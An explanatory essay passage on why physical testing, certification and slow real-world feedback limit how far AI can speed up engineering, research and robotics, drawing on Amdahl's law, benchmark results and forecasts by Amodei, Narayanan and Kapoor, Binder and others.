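Suppose the bracket needs three rounds, each with two weeks of design, three weeks of manufacture and one week of testing, followed by 12 weeks of certification. That takes 30 weeks in total. If AI made design instantaneous, the total would fall to 24 weeks. If the first prototype were also good enough, it would fall to 16 weeks, all spent on manufacture, testing and certification.

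Some certification tests take about as long whatever the design. For the A380, Airbus used a full-size airframe on a test rig to simulate 47,500 flights, two and a half times the planned service life. At about 60 flights a day, this took some 26 months. A better wing would have needed the same number of simulated flights. US rules allow a manufacturer to sell an airliner before such a test ends, but until it does, no aircraft of that type may make more than half as many flights as the test has completed.

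Novel designs can need more testing than ordinary ones. The US rules accept structural analysis without a test only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the analysis to be reliable. An ordinary bracket may qualify, but a branching, bone-like one from a generative tool, 3D-printed in a new alloy, probably won't. Its makers would also have to establish how strong the printed metal is. They would need to break 299 specimens to show with 95% confidence that 99% exceed a given strength, without assuming how strength is distributed.

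Many products, such as shelf brackets, need no regulator's approval and so face no such minimum. Cars fall in between. US carmakers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without waiting for a government decision, but the vehicles must still pass the prescribed crash tests if the regulator runs them. Grosser writes that simulation now replaces many physical crash and wind-tunnel tests in car development without sacrificing safety, but gives no figures. If that is right, simulation shortens the rounds of development, as expected from the formula. For AI-generated designs, Grosser expects certification to rely on fixed model versions, recorded instructions and standard sets of tests. This would make the evidence easier to audit, but the rig would still need its 26 months.

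## How long will physical testing hold automation back?

Even instant design would save only a fifth of the time in the bracket programme. Amdahl's law, which also limited ENPIRE's robot fleet, gives the general rule. If AI makes a share f of a programme s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)*

Suppose thinking, including design, analysis and planning, takes up 60% of a development programme's time, and AI makes it 100 times as fast. The programme then takes 0.4 + 0.006, or about 41%, of its former time, so it runs about 2.5 times as fast. Speeding up the thinking further would add almost nothing, because the other 40% takes as long as before. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI accelerates at least 90% of the work.

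The formula treats the amount of testing as fixed, but engineers test because they can't predict the result well enough. Better thinking can skip tests whose results are easy to predict and choose ones that separate rival explanations. It can also get more out of finished tests, since Fedus says Periodic's scientists had more data than they could interpret. If better choices cut testing by a factor of m, the formula becomes

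*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) ÷ m + f ÷ s)*

Halving the tests in the example (m = 2) raises the overall speed-up from 2.5 to 4.9. Once thinking is fast, a modest cut in testing increases the overall speed-up more than making thinking even faster could.

### How much testing can better thinking save?

The most direct measurement of m comes from AI research, where the experiments run on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data and training small language models. The model under test describes experiments and reads the results, while a fixed coding agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. Models are compared with the best human attempt on each task.

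If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. If the 2.3 multiplier applied to all the testing in the example above, the whole programme would run 5.6 times as fast instead of 2.5 times.

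In one test of how thinking replaces trials, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while each of its experiments ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as before and cost 53% more, but the confidence interval for that ratio (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain in efficiency.

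In the other, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same run. Compared with guessing that the next score will equal the last one, the best models have removed about half of the error that isn't due to random variation. Such predictions save computing time because researchers can skip experiments whose results are predictable enough.

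The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months. Most of the recent gain therefore comes from reaching good results sooner rather than reaching better ones.

### Why laboratories may gain less

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check. Scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise, and the researcher sees a score that closely tracks the final one. When they withheld the scoring method and the intermediate scores on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Chance could explain the drop with so few tasks, and the experts in the comparison could still see their scores. But many physical projects resemble the harder version. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 had to work from yields in small wells, which did not reliably show which mixture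 would be cheapest in tubes.

The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This is a minor fault when noise is low, but in Ginkgo's laboratory, where identical wells typically differed by 17% even after improvements, it could lead a model to spend weeks following up chance results.

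The models succeeded by tuning and combining published methods. None of the 540 final submissions that the team classified contained a component new to the literature. Reusing published methods works well in machine learning, where researchers publish much of their code, but it would probably work less well in materials science, where papers leave out many steps and almost all failures.

Choosing experiments cleverly also doesn't remove the tests that prove a finished design safe, such as the A380's fatigue test. If half of the testing in the example is of this kind, a multiplier of 2.3 on the other half gives an overall speed-up of 3.4. Even if AI eliminated the other half, the overall speed-up would be only 4.9.

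There is some evidence of substitution in engineering. GPT-6 Astra improved the stent about three times as much as an industrial optimiser did with the same 15 simulations. But that result also came from simulation, and nobody has yet published a comparison like TasteVal in which models and experts use the same physical laboratory and the same number of trials, so the value of m for real hardware is unknown.

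### A slow world and ways around it

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei lists the speed of the outside world first among the things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments must be done in sequence. A major project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. He also lists missing data, chaotic systems, laws and the limits of physics.

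Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing a laboratory method to answer a question that used to require live animals. This would raise m, but it would take time, because researchers have to check a new method against the old one before they can rely on it. The battery surrogate, for example, needed 41 batteries that had already run to failure.

Amodei guesses that the rate of major biological discoveries, now perhaps one a year, could rise tenfold or more. By the formula, thinking would have to take up at least 90% of a single project's duration for the project to go ten times as fast. His claim is easier to satisfy because it concerns the number of discoveries, not how long each takes, and a hundred projects can grow their cell cultures at the same time. He also argues that much of the delay occurs outside the laboratory. Biologists have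 known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

This example starts from a success, so it doesn't show how many other neglected ideas looked equally promising and would have failed after years of experiments. The tenfold figure is a guess by someone with long experience in biology who also runs a company that would benefit if it were right.

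Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the outside world to hold automation back for much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, the program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop of practice and feedback, but AlphaZero needed only a few hours. The cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much their driving could increase from one round to the next.

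Suppose each round may cover ten times as many miles as the last. Going from 10,000 miles to 100 million then takes four increases, and if each requires two years of good results, the process takes eight years, however quickly the software improves between rounds. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so a similar loop may have to run separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

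In a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against this view, as would truly convincing simulations. He also stressed the consequences of errors, which he treats as a separate matter from the difficulty of collecting data. Cotra worries that companies may develop systems that learn new tasks from very few examples, mostly by training them on simulations and the companies' own internal work. Those systems could then move into the outside world with little warning.

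The results so far differ by task. Legged robots now learn to walk entirely in simulation, which is evidence against the speed limit. The Darmstadt heating policy cut costs in simulation but raised them slightly in the factory, which is evidence for it. Robots have also learned to insert cables in a few hours of real practice, partly because a failed insertion costs almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies much better to cars, aircraft and medicine than to assembly with cheap parts.

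### Could robots build more robots?

A third group thinks these limits will matter much less once machines can do all the work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked control. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder estimates that physical output could double roughly every year if robots did all the work and the economy reinvested its output. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in well under two years.

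Long tests of new products hardly affect this result, because the calculation holds technology at its 2017 level and the factories would make more of existing products. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, which reports the same annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Slow trials matter before the period the calculation covers, while robots are still learning the work. Binder gives no start date for that period, saying that nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

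Binder argues that even if one task in 20 resists automation and people must still do it, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is the partial speed-up formula with f at 95% and s infinite. It works for labour because people freed from the other 19 tasks can move to the last one. But extra workers can't shorten waiting time, such as the time a fatigue test or a cell culture takes to finish.

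Binder's figures for robots also look optimistic compared with current machines. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but only if it worked as fast as the person for all 1,000 hours. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) finds that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Running 20 hours a day, such a robot would do two to seven hours of human work daily and pay for itself in five to 16 months, before maintenance. Many factories would still accept that payback period. Epoch AI considers speed a smaller obstacle than transfer to new tasks and settings, since most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one place.

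Some forecasts go much further. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week. It describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories build products atom by atom.

An economy could not double every week with today's manufacturing methods, because production takes too long. An advanced chip takes three months or more to make, and an economy that doubled weekly would grow about 8,000-fold in 13 weeks. Its factories would have to start making chips now for that much larger economy. Weekly doubling would need new manufacturing methods, which would first have to be developed and tested at the speed of the older ones.

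### Hands, data and fleets

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, disagrees with Binder about hardware. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026), he writes that a human hand has about two dozen ways of moving and roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match the human hand on one attribute, but none matches its combination of flexibility, strength, sensitivity and durability. Companies have packed thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but the sensors don't survive heavy use. Newman also warns against judging progress by videos, which may show the one success in 100 attempts. A robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

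Binder answers that people have farmed and welded with simple hook prostheses, and that a factory can mount a tool directly on a robot's arm. Experiments with real robots support this for repeated work, since robots with simple grippers have learned to fit timing belts and memory cards. But they support Newman for work such as plumbing a bathroom, where the robot must cope with stuck bolts, tight spaces and soft materials it hasn't encountered before. Robot hands for these jobs may need several generations of development, each with its own wear tests.

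Potter is more concerned about data. The largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens, drawn from a stock of good public text that Epoch AI estimated at around 300 trillion tokens in 2024. A robotics company has to record its own data. At the teleoperation prices given earlier, $117 to $520 per usable hour, a million hours would cost $117 million to $520 million. A thousand operators, each recording four usable hours a day, would finish in 250 working days. This is expensive but well within a large AI company's budget, so the data shortage could end within a few years if a million hours were enough. Nobody knows whether they would be, and recordings of the same few tasks in the same few rooms would help much less than varied ones.

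Others expect shared fleets to close most of the gap. SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by Praveen Selvaraj and Ville Kuosmanen, predicts that reinforcement learning on real robots is about to become the main constraint on progress. It also cites maintenance as an obstacle, because a research robot runs only when all of its hundreds of parts work at once. If 200 parts each worked 99% of the time, independently of one another, the robot would work only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per part, it would work 82% of the time.

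Their company, Safe Robotics, is building a fleet that other developers can use remotely, and aims to cut the wait for a test on real robots from days or weeks to hours. That looks achievable for short tasks, since a hundred robots could run the 3,000 one-minute trials needed for a 99.9% reliability claim in half an hour, plus the time for resets. Learning is harder to speed up. Removing all the resets and other overhead from Physical Intelligence's Ethernet practice would make the session at most eight times as fast, and ENPIRE's fleet achieved a much smaller speedup than that.

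Cheaper robot arms make fleets affordable, and Vedder's plan to train robots in simulation would leave fewer physical trials to run. Together, these two changes could plausibly remove most of the delay for tasks that last seconds and damage nothing. They would help much less with a part that wears out over months, because extra machines don't shorten each round of testing.

### Faster code, few extra releases

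We can test all these positions against software, where trials are already fast and cheap. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, before most people used such tools. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

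| Measure of output | Change after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | up 180% |
| Projects worked on | up 50% |
| Releases | up 30% |

The gain shrinks at each step towards a finished product. The partial speed-up formula gives the same result if writing code accounts for about a quarter of the work behind a release. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At an elasticity of 0, extra code would add nothing without matching human work, while at 1 or above, more code alone could raise final output without limit.

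Demand may be another bottleneck. The number of new apps has grown in three of four large marketplaces and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four marketplaces. The new apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, although the groups followed similar trends before adoption. It covers mainly public projects and leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Newer agents may also take over more of the reviewing. Even so, a 30% rise in releases is small for a field where a test takes minutes and a failed trial means discarding a container. Engineers who design physical products have similar human steps, including agreeing requirements with the customer and approving the evidence for certification. Those steps would take as long as they do now even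 if every physical test were instant.
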